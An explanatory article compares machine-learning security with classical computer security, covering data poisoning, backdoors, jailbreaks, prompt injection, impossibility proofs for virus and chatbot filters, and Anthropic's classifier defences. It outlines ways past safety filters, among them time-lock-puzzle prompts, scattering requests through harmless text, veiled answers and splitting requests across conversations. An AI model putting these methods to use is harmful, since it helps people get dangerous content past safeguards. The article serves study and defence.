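# Analogies between machine-learning security and classical computer security

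## How machine-learning systems are attacked and what computer security offers as a model

Machine-learning security, also called adversarial machine learning, is the study of attacks on systems that learn their behaviour from data, and of defences against those attacks. It developed alongside computer security and borrowed many of its terms. People speak of trojans in a neural network, prompts that spread like worms, injecting instructions into a chatbot and patching a model. In ordinary software, each of these terms refers to a known cause or effect and comes with decades of practical advice. That advice applies to systems that nobody programmed line by line in some cases but not others, even when the term seems to fit.

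### Training and use

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as mail into spam and legitimate mail, network traffic into normal and suspicious, or photographs into kinds of object. To get the sorting rule, developers collect examples, label each with the right answer, and run an algorithm that searches a family of candidate rules for the one that does best on the examples. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) describes the algorithm as taking pairs (x, y) of an input and its label and picking the function f that minimises the sum of ℓ(f(x), y) over all the pairs. The loss ℓ is zero when the answer is right, and for wrong answers it is often the square of the error.

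*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, targets SpamBayes, a free spam filter that is a small-scale example of a system that learns from examples. SpamBayes gives each word a raw score of s / (s + h), where s is the share of spam in the training set that contains the word and h is the share of legitimate mail that contains it. A word found in 5% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail has a raw score of about 0.83. The program then adjusts the scores of words that rarely appear in the training set. To classify a new message, it combines the scores of the most informative words into a number between 0 and 1. It labels the message legitimate if the number is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" otherwise. A neural network uses millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, instead of a table of word scores, and people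 cannot simply read off from the weights why an input got its label. But both systems learn from examples, so anyone who influences those examples also influences how the system labels new inputs.

Training of this kind usually assumes that future inputs will come from the same distribution as the training examples, an assumption statisticians call stationarity. It roughly holds for handwriting on envelopes, but an opponent has no reason to follow it. A spammer can write messages unlike any in the training set or try to get messages into the training set, and most of the attacks below use one of these two methods.

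Developers first train a language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, over a huge quantity of text, much of it from the web. They then train it further on example answers and on human judgements of which answers are better, partly so that it refuses harmful requests. In use, the model receives one stretch of text, called the context, and continues it. The context can hold the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's question, and documents that the surrounding software has fetched. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its output causes actions such as sending mail or running code. The results of each action go back into the context, and the model continues from there.

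### Where an attacker can act

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute, is the current reference for terms. It classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, which together make up a threat model.

Attackers can target a machine-learning system in four main places. Training data is exposed because developers gather it from many sources that no single body controls, and large public datasets are often lists of links to other people's servers. The model file is exposed because companies commonly build on models trained by others. Anyone with an account can supply inputs. If the model reads web pages or mail, or operates tools, an outsider who controls a page or sends a message can reach it without an account. Attackers also differ in how much they know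 about the model. A white-box attacker knows it completely, a black-box attacker can only send queries and see the answers, and a gray-box attacker has partial knowledge. An attacker who also knows which defence is in place can mount an adaptive attack, which is a much harder test of that defence.

Evasion means giving a trained model an input, called an adversarial example, that is designed to make it answer wrongly. Spammers were doing this before researchers named it. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) recounts how they misspelled words that filters count against a message, added words typical of legitimate mail, and in 2005 began moving the text into attached images. Vassilev and colleagues cite a cruder case in which, according to US prosecutors, a New Jersey man wore various wigs to get fake driver's licences past the face-recognition service ID.me, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment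 fraud. In such attacks, the disguised input must still serve the attacker's purpose, which may be called a payload constraint. Spam must remain readable enough to sell something, and altered malware must still run.

Data poisoning is tampering with training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. Nelson and colleagues assumed an attacker whose mail ends up in the victim's training set, always labeled "spam". Adding 101 such messages to a training set of 10,000 made ordinary words count as signs of spam, and the SpamBayes filter then misfiled so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing by keeping the filter. The attack was less stealthy than the 1% share of messages suggests, as the paper concedes, because the messages were very long. At 2% of the mail, they contained six to seven times as many words as the entire original training set. In a narrower version, the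 attacker tried to block one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. An attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target message changed how the filter classified 60% of the 20 targets.

A backdoor is behaviour hidden in a trained model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, a door camera might recognise every employee correctly but identify anyone wearing one style of sunglasses as the director. Researchers have built face-recognition backdoors with sunglasses and earrings as triggers. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data or altering the model, and ordinary testing is unlikely to find it because the test data lack the trigger.

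Language models brought two more attacks. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. For example, a user who is refused dangerous instructions may get them by rewording the request. Prompt injection places instructions in material that the model reads, and the model follows them against the wishes of its user or developer. For example, an assistant asked to summarise the day's mail may find a message containing an instruction to forward other messages to a stranger, and forward them. Vassilev and colleagues use "prompt injection" more broadly, to cover both direct attacks by the user and indirect attacks by a third party. The narrower use separates jailbreaks, in which the user works against the developer's restrictions, from attacks like the mail example, in which the user is the victim.

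### The vocabulary of computer security

NIST defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a system, its security procedures, its internal controls or its implementation that a threat source could exploit or trigger, a definition that the coordination centre CERT/CC repeats. A vulnerability can arise at any stage from design to deployment. An exploit is a tool or technique that uses a vulnerability. A patch is a software change that removes or reduces a vulnerability.

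Malware is the general word for harmful programs. A virus inserts copies of itself into other programs or files and runs when somebody opens them. A worm is a standalone program that copies itself from machine to machine, often without human help. A trojan horse looks useful but also does something harmful, and it need not copy itself. These names describe how a program spreads or gets in, not what it does afterward, such as stealing passwords or encrypting a disk.

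A security policy states who may do what with which data. For example, payroll clerks may read salaries, but only the manager may change them. Operating systems can enforce such rules through a reference monitor, a small tamperproof component that checks every action before it takes effect. A program can still cause a breach if it is tricked into using its privileges for an outsider, in which case it is called a "confused deputy". Security engineers classify breaches as failures of confidentiality (secrets leak), integrity (data or behaviour becomes wrong), or availability (the service becomes unusable).

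Vassilev and colleagues apply the three classical categories of confidentiality, integrity and availability to machine learning, renaming the first "privacy". For generative models they add a fourth, misuse, which has no obvious place in the old scheme. A user who gets weapon-making advice from a chatbot has not necessarily read anyone's files, corrupted any data or shut anything down. The user was entitled to use the service but received text that its owner wanted to withhold. The broken rule concerns the meaning of the output, which a program can check far less exactly than whether a clerk has changed a salary.

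### A short history

Biggio and Roli complain that many papers date the field from 2014, when deep networks became its main subject. They date it from 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed soon after by Lowd and Meek, studied how a few well-chosen changes could get spam past simple filters. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues asked whether machine learning can be secure. With network intrusion detectors in mind, they sorted attacks by whether the attacker alters the training or only probes the finished system, whether the aim is to slip something through or to cause so many errors that the owner switches the detector off, and whether the attack has one target or many. Much of this classification survives in NIST's taxonomy. The first known poisoning attack, also in 2006, targeted a system that generated signatures for detecting worms. The early targets in machine learning were thus security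 tools, which helps explain where the vocabulary came from. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way of computing adversarial examples, one of them for image-recognising neural networks, and many papers on images followed. From 2022, as chatbots reached a mass public, attention moved to language models, and since then to agents. In March 2025 Vassilev and colleagues described security research on agents as still at an early stage, although the field as a whole had produced more than 11,000 papers since 2021.

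### When a comparison is more than a shared word

An analogy between machine-learning security and computer security is useful to a defender when the relations between the parts carry over as well as the names. In software, a flaw makes an exploit possible, and a patch removes the flaw, so the exploit stops working on every patched machine. Further training of a model in response to an attack resembles a patch, but it may not remove the underlying flaw. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) discusses a demonstration in which false images of stop signs and pedestrians, projected onto the road, made a self-driving car brake or swerve. Retraining on such images can often stop that particular trick, but attackers then look for inputs that the new training did not cover, and the defender faces the same problem again.

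The same paper shows that some parts of the analogy can hold while others fail, even within a single system. The team, mostly from Microsoft Research, had full access to deployed machine-learning products with millions of users. Threat modelling carried over well, as did the principle of work factor, which means making an attack laborious when it can't be made impossible. Even with complete knowledge of a system, the team's attacks seldom succeeded at the first attempt, and they concluded that a system that stops answering after several bad inputs would make an attacker's work meaningfully harder. Two more basic practices, rejecting invalid inputs and patching, ran into serious difficulty. This is one team's experience with one company's systems, and it predates the public chatbots, but it gives a reason to test a comparison part by part.

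Four questions do most of that work.

1. Is the cause of the weakness the same? A programmer can often trace a software vulnerability to a particular mistake. A model can fail with every line of its code correct, because of what it learned from the data. Advice that depends on the cause, such as "find the faulty line", then has nothing to grip.

2. Is the attacker under the same constraints? Some defences lean on what the attacker cannot afford to change. If a hostile program has to open a network connection to be of any use, a defender can watch for the connection. An attacker with no payload to preserve gives the defender no such fixed point.

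3. Is the classical remedy available? Sometimes the diagnosis carries over and the treatment does not. Users of open-source software can often audit the code for hidden flaws; as Vassilev and colleagues point out, they may be unable to audit a model's weights in the same way.

4. Can success be measured in the same way? Some cryptographic methods come with a proof that they are secure under stated conditions. The widely used learning algorithms have no such proof, so their defenders rely on tests, and often report "robust accuracy": the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter each one within a fixed limit. Evtimov and colleagues object that such a score assumes an attacker whose abilities never change. There is also a plainer difficulty with percentages. A filter that stops 99% of attacks sounds good, but if each attempt has an independent 1%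 chance, someone who makes 100 attempts gets at least one through about 63% of the time.

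## Malware detection as a model for recognising hostile inputs

An antivirus program allows or blocks each file before it runs, and a chatbot's input filter does the same with each request before the model answers. Attackers can study either defence, change their input and try again. Malware researchers worked under these conditions for decades before chatbots reached the public. They developed methods that work tolerably well, but they also have a proof that no such method can be complete.

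### Signatures, disguises and behaviour

The oldest way to recognise malware is by its signature, a string of bytes that occurs in the harmful program and hardly anywhere else. *Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) gives the example of a virus that puts the line 1234567 at the top of every file it infects. A user can replace the normal run command with one that refuses to run any file beginning with that line. This check is fast and reliable, but it fails if the virus writer changes the line to 123456.

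Polymorphic malware makes such changes automatically each time it copies itself. Cohen's version, which he called an evolutionary virus, inserts random, useless statements between the ones it needs, so its copies can all look different while doing the same damage.

Behavioural detection monitors what a program does, such as which files it opens or changes, rather than what its code looks like. This is difficult because a virus uses only operating system services that legitimate programs also use. Cohen's example is a compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself meets his definition of a virus, because it modifies another program to include an evolved copy of itself. A defender can still set a threshold for actions that are rare in normal use and raise an alarm when a program exceeds it. An attacker who knows the threshold will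 stay below it, but Cohen still thought it worthwhile because staying below it slows the virus down.

### From virus scanner to learned filter

A list of banned phrases used to screen a chatbot's inputs is a signature scanner, and a user can get past it by rewording the request. A filter trained on examples of hostile and ordinary requests works more like a generalised signature. It learns what the hostile examples have in common, so it can catch wordings that nobody listed. Evading this filter corresponds to polymorphism in malware, since the attacker produces variants with the same purpose until the filter fails to recognise one.

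In a 2019 talk, Tudor Dumitras, who worked at the antivirus company Symantec before moving to the University of Maryland, argued that machine-learning researchers should study the history of malware detection. Learning systems were open to a wide range of attacks and had no systematic defences, he said, and a similar arms race had already run for 30 years in malware detection (Dumitras, 2019, *Research Challenges for the Security of Machine Learning*).

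That arms race makes filters harder to train and test. Ceschin, Gomes and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning (In) Security*, report that 68% of the phishing emails that Gmail blocks differ from one day to the next. Antivirus products may also take 20 or 30 days to settle on a label for a new threat. Many published detectors look better than they are because researchers mixed old and new samples before splitting them into training and test sets, so the detectors learned from attacks that, in real use, would not have happened yet. The same mistake is easy to make with jailbreaks. A filter that blocks held-out examples of last month's jailbreaks may do much worse on new ones.

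### What a disguise costs the attacker

Malware authors have much less freedom to alter a program than someone altering an image, who can change any pixel to any other colour and still have a valid picture. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021) explain in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* that replacing an instruction that writes a file with one that reads a file changes what the program does, and altering an arbitrary byte may crash it. They also doubt that the idea of a "small" change means much for malware, since nobody can say which of two system calls is closer to a third.

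Pierazzi and colleagues turned this payload constraint into a formal definition in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019). A malware classifier does not work on an app directly. It works on a list of numbers, called features, that another program extracts from the app. Finding a list of numbers that fools the classifier is fairly easy. The attacker then needs a real, working app that yields those numbers, and the changes that keep the app working also alter features that the attacker had no wish to touch. The paper sets four conditions for a sequence of changes T that turns an app z into a disguised app T(z):

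- The attacker can make every change in T automatically, using a stated set of available transformations.
- T(z) still does what z did, as judged by a suite of automated tests.
- T(z) is plausible, meaning that a human analyst would accept it as an ordinary app.
- Simple cleaning of the file before classification does not undo the disguise.

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks* also presents an attack designed to meet these conditions and tests it on 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018. *DroidBreaker* (2026), a later attack on Android malware detectors, still requires the app to work but no longer strictly requires plausibility or resistance to cleaning. The paper argues that nobody has tested whether disguised apps look plausible to people, and that cleaning is harder to do well than its advocates claim. The objection seems fair, since much malware only has to get past a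 machine.

Jailbreaks carry a payload too, because the attacker wants a correct and detailed answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions, first plainly and then under two disguises that had helped attackers get past a filter. Accuracy was 74.2% on the plain questions, 49% under one disguise and 32.3% under the other. The need to preserve the payload therefore constrains text as well, but less strictly, since a disguised program usually works or crashes, whereas a disguised question gets a somewhat worse answer. The gap between the two disguises also suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less, as the team acknowledges.

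### Why no program recognises every virus

Cohen proved in the 1980s that a perfect virus detector cannot exist. Suppose that somebody has written a program D that takes the text of any program, always finishes, and always answers correctly whether that program is a virus, meaning that it infects other programs when run. An opponent can then write a program, CV, that contains a copy of D and works as follows:

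1. CV runs D on CV's own text.
2. If D answers "virus", CV stops and infects nothing.
3. If D answers "not a virus", CV infects another program.

If D classifies CV as a virus, CV is harmless, and if D classifies it as not a virus, CV is a virus. D is wrong either way, which contradicts the assumption that it is always right. This argument applies to any detector, so no perfect detector exists. Cohen used the same method to show that no program can always decide whether two programs that evolved from one virus are equivalent. In the journal version of this work, *Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1987) concluded that defence against viruses is infeasible in large classes of systems.

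A second proof reaches the same result without using a program that contains its own detector. Evans's *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* starts from Alan Turing's discovery that no program can decide, for every program P, whether P eventually stops. For any P, one can build a new program that first runs P and then infects a file. The new program redirects all of P's changes to a temporary copy of the files, so that P cannot infect anything itself. The new program is a virus exactly when P stops, so a perfect virus detector would solve Turing's problem, which is impossible. The same argument works if the new program deletes files or sends mail instead of infecting a file. More generally, Rice's theorem states that if some programs have a given behaviour and others lack it, no program can decide in every case which ones have it.

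These proofs show that every detector fails on some program. 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) lists the existence of undetectable viruses as a second classic result, alongside Cohen's. These viruses evolve in such a way that no detector can recognise all their forms without error.

### Counterparts for language models

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applies Rice's theorem to chatbots. Language models read and write computer code, and the theorem rules out a filter that always decides correctly whether to block code based on what the code would do when run. The paper notes that this argument is limited because the theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory and covers programs, whereas most requests to a chatbot are ordinary prose.

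The paper therefore adds a result for text of limited length. It assumes that a model can apply any reversible code to its answer when a user asks it to, and that a coded answer is as harmful as the plain one if the user can decode it. If a filter permits some strings and forbids others, equal numbers of each can be paired off, and the pairing is a code that turns every forbidden string in the selection into a permitted one. The filter cannot distinguish an innocent permitted string from one that stands for its forbidden partner, so by the second assumption it must forbid the permitted string too. So the filter must permit everything or forbid everything.

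The argument depends mostly on the second assumption, which forbids even a weather report because some user might hold a code that gives it another meaning. No real filter aims at that standard. The user must also tell the model which code to apply, so the instruction appears in the conversation. Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result does not cover a filter that examines the request and the answer together, though they expect other difficulties to remain.

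*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) argues from limited computing time instead of undecidability. A filter has to use less computing than the model it protects, because one that used as much would double the running cost, and one as capable as the model would raise the question of who checks the filter. The paper shows that an attacker can exploit this difference in computing with a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic device that the sender can create quickly but anyone else needs a known amount of computing time to solve. In the standard construction, the sender multiplies two large primes to get a number N, and the solver must square a starting number t times, keeping only the remainder after division by N each time. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra computers do not help. The sender can take a shortcut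 by using the two primes.

The attack starts with any source of innocent prompts that chooses randomly among many plausible next words. The attacker instead makes these choices using the digits of a puzzle that hides a harmful instruction. Since the digits look random to anyone without time to solve the puzzle, the resulting prompt looks like any other innocent prompt. A model that runs long enough can recover the digits, solve the puzzle and follow the instruction. A filter that runs much faster than the model cannot detect that there is an instruction. Cohen sketched a similar idea in 1984 with the roles reversed, proposing to rewrite a login program so thoroughly that a virus looking for it could not recognise it in the time available.

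The theorem proves that models with this weakness exist, but not that ChatGPT or Claude is one of them. Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct behaves in a contrived way, but say that cryptographers have often seen contrived weaknesses turn into real ones. They cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum, a blockchain platform, through a flaw that had once seemed purely theoretical. Such cases are a reason to take the result seriously, but they don't show how likely the attack is today.

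A further theorem in the same paper concerns filters on answers, and it holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. It assumes that the harm is hidden in the answer and that neither the model nor the filter has access to the standard that determines what is harmful. The paper gives the example of a complex business plan that subtly excludes certain clients. The paper also says that if harm is easy to recognise in the text, filtering answers is easy and the theorem does not apply. Both theorems concern filters without access to the model's inner workings, but some later filters have that access.

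### Living with errors

People still use antivirus software about forty years after Cohen's proof. Evans discusses this under the heading "Impossibility is not Hopeless". The proof rules out a detector that is right about every possible program, but not one that is right about nearly all the programs people encounter. Even Turing's halting problem can be solved in principle on real computers, because their memory is finite and a program that returns the whole machine to an earlier state will repeat itself forever. This doesn't help in practice, because a machine with 16 kilobytes of memory can be in 2^131,072 different states, a number with more than 39,000 digits.

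A defender can also ask the easier question of how much risk a program poses. Bergstra and Ponse (2004) propose this in *A Bypass of Cohen's Impossibility Result*, using a notion of risk that another program can decide for a large class of behaviours. Instead of classifying a suspicious item, the defender can also change it, for example by letting a program write only to temporary copies of files. Ball and colleagues examine the equivalent for chatbots, a filter that rewrites prompts, and find that it faces similar obstacles if attackers can hide instructions that survive the rewriting.

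Cohen suggested accepting a detector that misses some viruses and flags some harmless programs in order to catch many other viruses. How useful such a detector is depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are hostile. A filter that catches 95% of the hostile requests and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the others would flag 95 hostile requests and about 10,000 harmless ones.

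- Hostile requests caught: 0.95 × 100 = 95.
- False alarms: 0.001 × 9,999,900 ≈ 10,000.
- Share of alarms that are correct, called precision: 95 / (95 + 10,000) ≈ 0.94%.

So more than 99 of every 100 alarms concern an innocent user, even though the filter wrongly flags only one ordinary request in a thousand. For half the alarms to be correct, the filter could raise only about 95 false alarms in 10 million requests, or roughly one in 105,000. Whether 10,000 false alarms are acceptable depends on what follows an alarm. If the chatbot declines to answer, one user in a thousand is annoyed. If the company closes accounts or calls the police, the filter is useless on its own.

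A second check on the flagged requests can help a great deal, but the gain depends on how different the two filters are. If the second filter had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would flag about 90 hostile requests and 10 innocent ones, a precision of about 90%. But the innocent requests that reach it are those the first filter wrongly flagged, such as questions from chemists and toxicologists, and a similar filter will probably wrongly flag many of them too.

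### Filters run as antivirus is run

Antivirus companies collect new samples, write new signatures and send them out. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tried the same cycle on jailbreaks because they had observed that attackers publicly broke even the best static defences within hours of release. In their scheme, the operator notices one successful jailbreak, and a language model writes many variants of it aimed at other forbidden requests. The operator then retrains a filter on the variants and ordinary requests.

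They tested this with six jailbreaking strategies against three language models, producing 1,000 variants per strategy. After one observed example of each strategy, the retrained filter cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240, and that of altered versions it had not been trained on by a factor of more than 15. Using all the variants, rather than none, lowered the average success rate over both sets of attacks from 12% to about 1.3%. Refusals of ordinary requests rose only slightly.

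One rival method in the experiment, close to a classical signature, used a language model to write literal text patterns that matched the observed attacks. After one example, these patterns also cut attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 15, but the retrained filter lost much less of its effect on the altered versions than the patterns did, as one would expect of a generalised signature.

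The experiment used altered attacks that were fixed in advance, so it did not test the hardest opponent, an attacker who adapts to the defence. Peng and colleagues note that people who know how the system responds might design attacks around it. The scheme also assumes that the operator can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards and that the first few successes do little harm. The second assumption is reasonable for insults or spam, but much less so if a single answer could help someone make a weapon.

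Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers try to stop attacks that no one has yet seen in use. The developers first write a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden topics (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). For chemical weapons, it permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then writes many example requests and answers of both kinds, and other programs translate them, paraphrase them and wrap them in known jailbreaks. The developers train two filters on these examples, one that checks the request and another that checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. When the rules change, the developers can generate new examples and retrain the filters, much as an antivirus company sends out an update.

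The team invited 405 people to attack an early version, with rewards of up to $15,000. Participants looked for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly all forbidden questions in a field, since someone without expertise would need many reliable answers to build a weapon. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. But this version refused far too many ordinary requests for public use. The team then built a more practical version and tested it automatically. It refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts that were not in its training data, against 14% for the model without filters. It also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic, or about 38,000 requests for the chatbot in the example above, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The human test result and the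 tolerable refusal rate therefore come from different versions.

Cunningham and colleagues developed the successor system in response to two kinds of attack on the original. Attackers scattered a forbidden request through harmless text so that the first filter missed it, or had the model answer in veiled language that looked innocent to the second filter. The remedy was a filter that examines the answer together with the request, a kind that Glukhov and colleagues had excluded from their strict result. This filter cost 50% more to run than the older pair, so the team put a cheap filter first and sent only suspicious conversations on to a better one.

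In the final version, the first filter is a linear probe. As the protected model produces each piece of text, its internal calculations yield a long list of numbers. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. This takes almost no extra computation, because the model has already produced the numbers. Because the probe uses the model's internal calculations, it is not one of the filters that Ball and colleagues prove inadequate. When the probe's score is high, as it was for about 5.5% of traffic, a separate language model examines the conversation and the system averages the two scores. The second check is useful because the probe and the language model make less similar mistakes than two separate language models do.

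Cunningham and colleagues had people attack each version and counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Running cost relative to older design | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for request and answer | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
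| One filter for the whole exchange | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter, then better filter | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then separate filter (final version) | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The newer design clearly saves a lot in cost, but its gain in security is harder to judge. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four high-risk vulnerabilities, but attackers found only one. With counts this small, luck could account for much of the difference, and the versions also protected different models. The paper's headline comparison is between the final refusal rate of 0.05% and the 2025 rate of 0.38%, but its rebuilt version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

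No one found a universal jailbreak for the final version in about 1,700 hours of trying. No one in the reward programme had found one for the previous version either, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. This history suggests treating the January 2026 result for the final version as evidence of how much work an attack takes.

### Harm in programs and harm in text

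Cohen defines a virus as a program that copies itself into other programs. In principle, this settles every case, because an analyst can run a program on an isolated machine and see whether it does so. No similar test exists for a paragraph about chemistry. The same explanation may help a student pass an exam or help someone else hurt people, depending on what the reader does with it.

The contrast is less sharp in practice because antivirus companies usually look for more than self-copying. Evans calls the decision about which program behaviour is malicious "highly subjective". A program that replaces the advertisements on web pages may be malware, an ad blocker that the owner wanted, or a nuisance that the owner accepted in exchange for something free. Still, the analyst knows what the program does and disagrees with others only about whether it is welcome, whereas the effect of text is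 often uncertain.

Researchers who measure jailbreaks therefore need an indirect way to judge whether an answer is harmful. Sharma and colleagues had a language model list the points that a dangerous answer would contain, then counted how many each answer covered. Cunningham and colleagues used the same method and treated an answer as harmful if it scored at least half as high as an unprotected model's. This makes comparisons possible, but the researchers chose the threshold, and an answer can cover many points and still get a crucial step wrong. The filters also depend on the company's choices, since their training examples come from rules that it wrote. Malware labels can be wrong too, but later evidence about what the program did may correct them, whereas a conversation seldom yields such evidence.

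Sometimes an answer can't be correctly labelled harmful or harmless on its own. Glukhov and colleagues describe users who ask for harmless pieces in separate conversations and assemble them into something harmful. They compare this to an Isaac Asimov story in which several robots, each forbidden to harm people, carry out innocent-looking steps that together poison someone. Only attackers who know how the pieces fit together can do this, but no single conversation contains anything for a filter to block. They advise relying less on recognising bad text and more on older security measures, such as monitoring users and controlling what each user and connected tool may do.

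## Small changes to images: a research field and its security scenario

A malware author can alter a program in any way that keeps it working. From 2013, much of the research on adversarial examples studied a different attacker, who alters a photograph so slightly that nobody would notice. Szegedy and colleagues had found that a classifier that labelled a picture correctly would label it differently after such a change to its pixels. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) recounts that this research began without any security motive. Within five years, dozens of papers described such changes as a serious threat to deployed systems and proposed defences.

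### The standard game

These papers nearly all used the same rules. The attacker receives an image x with its correct label y, drawn at random from the same source as the test images. The attacker may then add a change δ, which is a list of small amounts to add to the pixel values, as long as its size stays within a limit ε. The aim is to find

δ* = the δ that maximises L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

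Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, L, while the attacker adjusts the pixels to increase it. An attacker who knows the weights can compute the gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel to increase the loss fastest.

The norm ‖δ‖ₚ measures the size of the change, and researchers mostly use three versions of it:

- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value. A limit of 8/255 means that no value may move by more than 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.
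- ℓ2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- ℓ0 is the number of pixels that change at all.

The score is the share of images that the classifier f gets wrong after the attack:

robust error = average over (x, y) of 1[f(x + δ*) ≠ y].

The bracket is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and robust accuracy is one minus this average. Finding the best possible δ is intractable in general, so researchers use an approximate search. A weak search misses harmful changes, which makes the model look more robust than it is. By 2018, later tests had shown that 18 published defences were weaker than their inventors reported.

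The norms are also a poor guide to what people notice. A greyscale picture of 32 by 32 pixels might be black on the left half and white on the right, with brightness running from 0 to 1. Shifting it left by one pixel turns a column of 32 pixels from black to white. Hardly anyone would see the difference, but the largest change to any pixel is 1, about 32 times a limit of 8/255. The ℓ2 size of the shift is √32, or about 5.7, whereas changing all 1,024 pixels by 8/255 gives only about 1.0. The standard game therefore forbids the shift, and raising ε enough to allow it would also allow pictures that look nothing like the original.

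### Which attackers need small changes

Gilmer and colleagues at Google Brain and Princeton asked which real attackers would have to follow these rules. They sorted attackers by what each attacker is free to submit.

| Constraint | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given item, altered so that no person can tell it from the original | None found |
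| Content-preserving change | A given item, altered in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that a person would take for a real input | Disguising a banned visitor's face from a camera while guards look on |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Spam, or malware that still runs |
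| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

The boxing match shows how far these cases differ from the standard game. Pirates make large, obvious changes to the video, such as cropping it or adding a thick border. Viewers of the illegal stream are on the attacker's side, and they will put up with these changes as long as they can follow the fight.

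The standard rules fitted "well over fifty" recent defence papers and most closely matched the first row of the table. Yet Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real product or service whose attackers needed to make an indistinguishable change. A subtle change can help an attacker, for instance by delaying discovery, but an attacker who can't find one can usually make a bigger change or start from another image.

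The most common example in the defence papers was a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. Someone who wants to cause a crash at a junction has no reason to keep the alteration small. They can put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign, or knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow down in storms, so designers of self-driving cars have to deal with missing signs even without an attacker. Two other examples from the literature have similar problems. A number plate altered to confuse a traffic camera would lead to a human review, and a driver could use a spray or simulated mud instead. A cheque altered so that a machine reads a larger amount would fail as soon as a bank clerk looked at it, while an ordinary forgery might fool both the machine and the clerk.

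A defence built for the standard game can make a system less secure. In the paper's "test set attack", the attacker submits unmodified images until the classifier gets one wrong. Many of the defences made this attack easier because they reduced accuracy on ordinary images. One published comparison implied that a certain defence was worth the extra errors on ordinary images only if attackers who followed the assumed rules were present at least 7.1% of the time.

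The team also tested the best defence then known for a collection of handwritten digits. This defence had withstood many attacks within the ℓ∞ rules. When the team altered only the background, leaving the digit easy to read, the defended model got every image wrong. In a cruder attack, they drew a line across the image at a random angle, and half the time this caused an error within six tries.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with part of this. He had helped to set up the standard game as a toy problem, in the hope that its solution would carry over to harder ones. In a separate passage of the paper, he argues that counting errors misses what matters for security, such as whether an attacker can find an error easily and repeat it at will. This is a fair reply to the test set attack, because an attacker who waits for a natural mistake may wait a long time, whereas a gradient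 attack produces an error from almost any image if the model has no defence. But his argument doesn't identify a real attacker who fits the standard game, and the paper reports that the best solutions to the toy problem had not carried over to other kinds of attack.

The search for a real case dates from 2018, but later experience with deployed products supported its findings. Evtimov and colleagues concluded in 2020 that most relevant attackers cannot make tiny changes to a model's input and would not limit themselves to tiny changes if they could. Many of the vulnerabilities the team found came from the ordinary code that combined several models' outputs. When an attacker had to use a physical object in front of a video camera, the deception often failed from one frame to the next.

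### What attackers were found to do

If small computed changes were a practical way to attack, some criminals should be using them. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for evidence that they do. A public database of AI incidents contained no case that involved gradients. The team then obtained data from a cybersecurity company whose deep-learning system detects phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the system flagged about 9,000 samples as uncertain and passed them to human experts. Most of the phishing pages among them were unlike anything in the training set. In a small subset of the rest, the team found tricks that had been used for decades and still worked.

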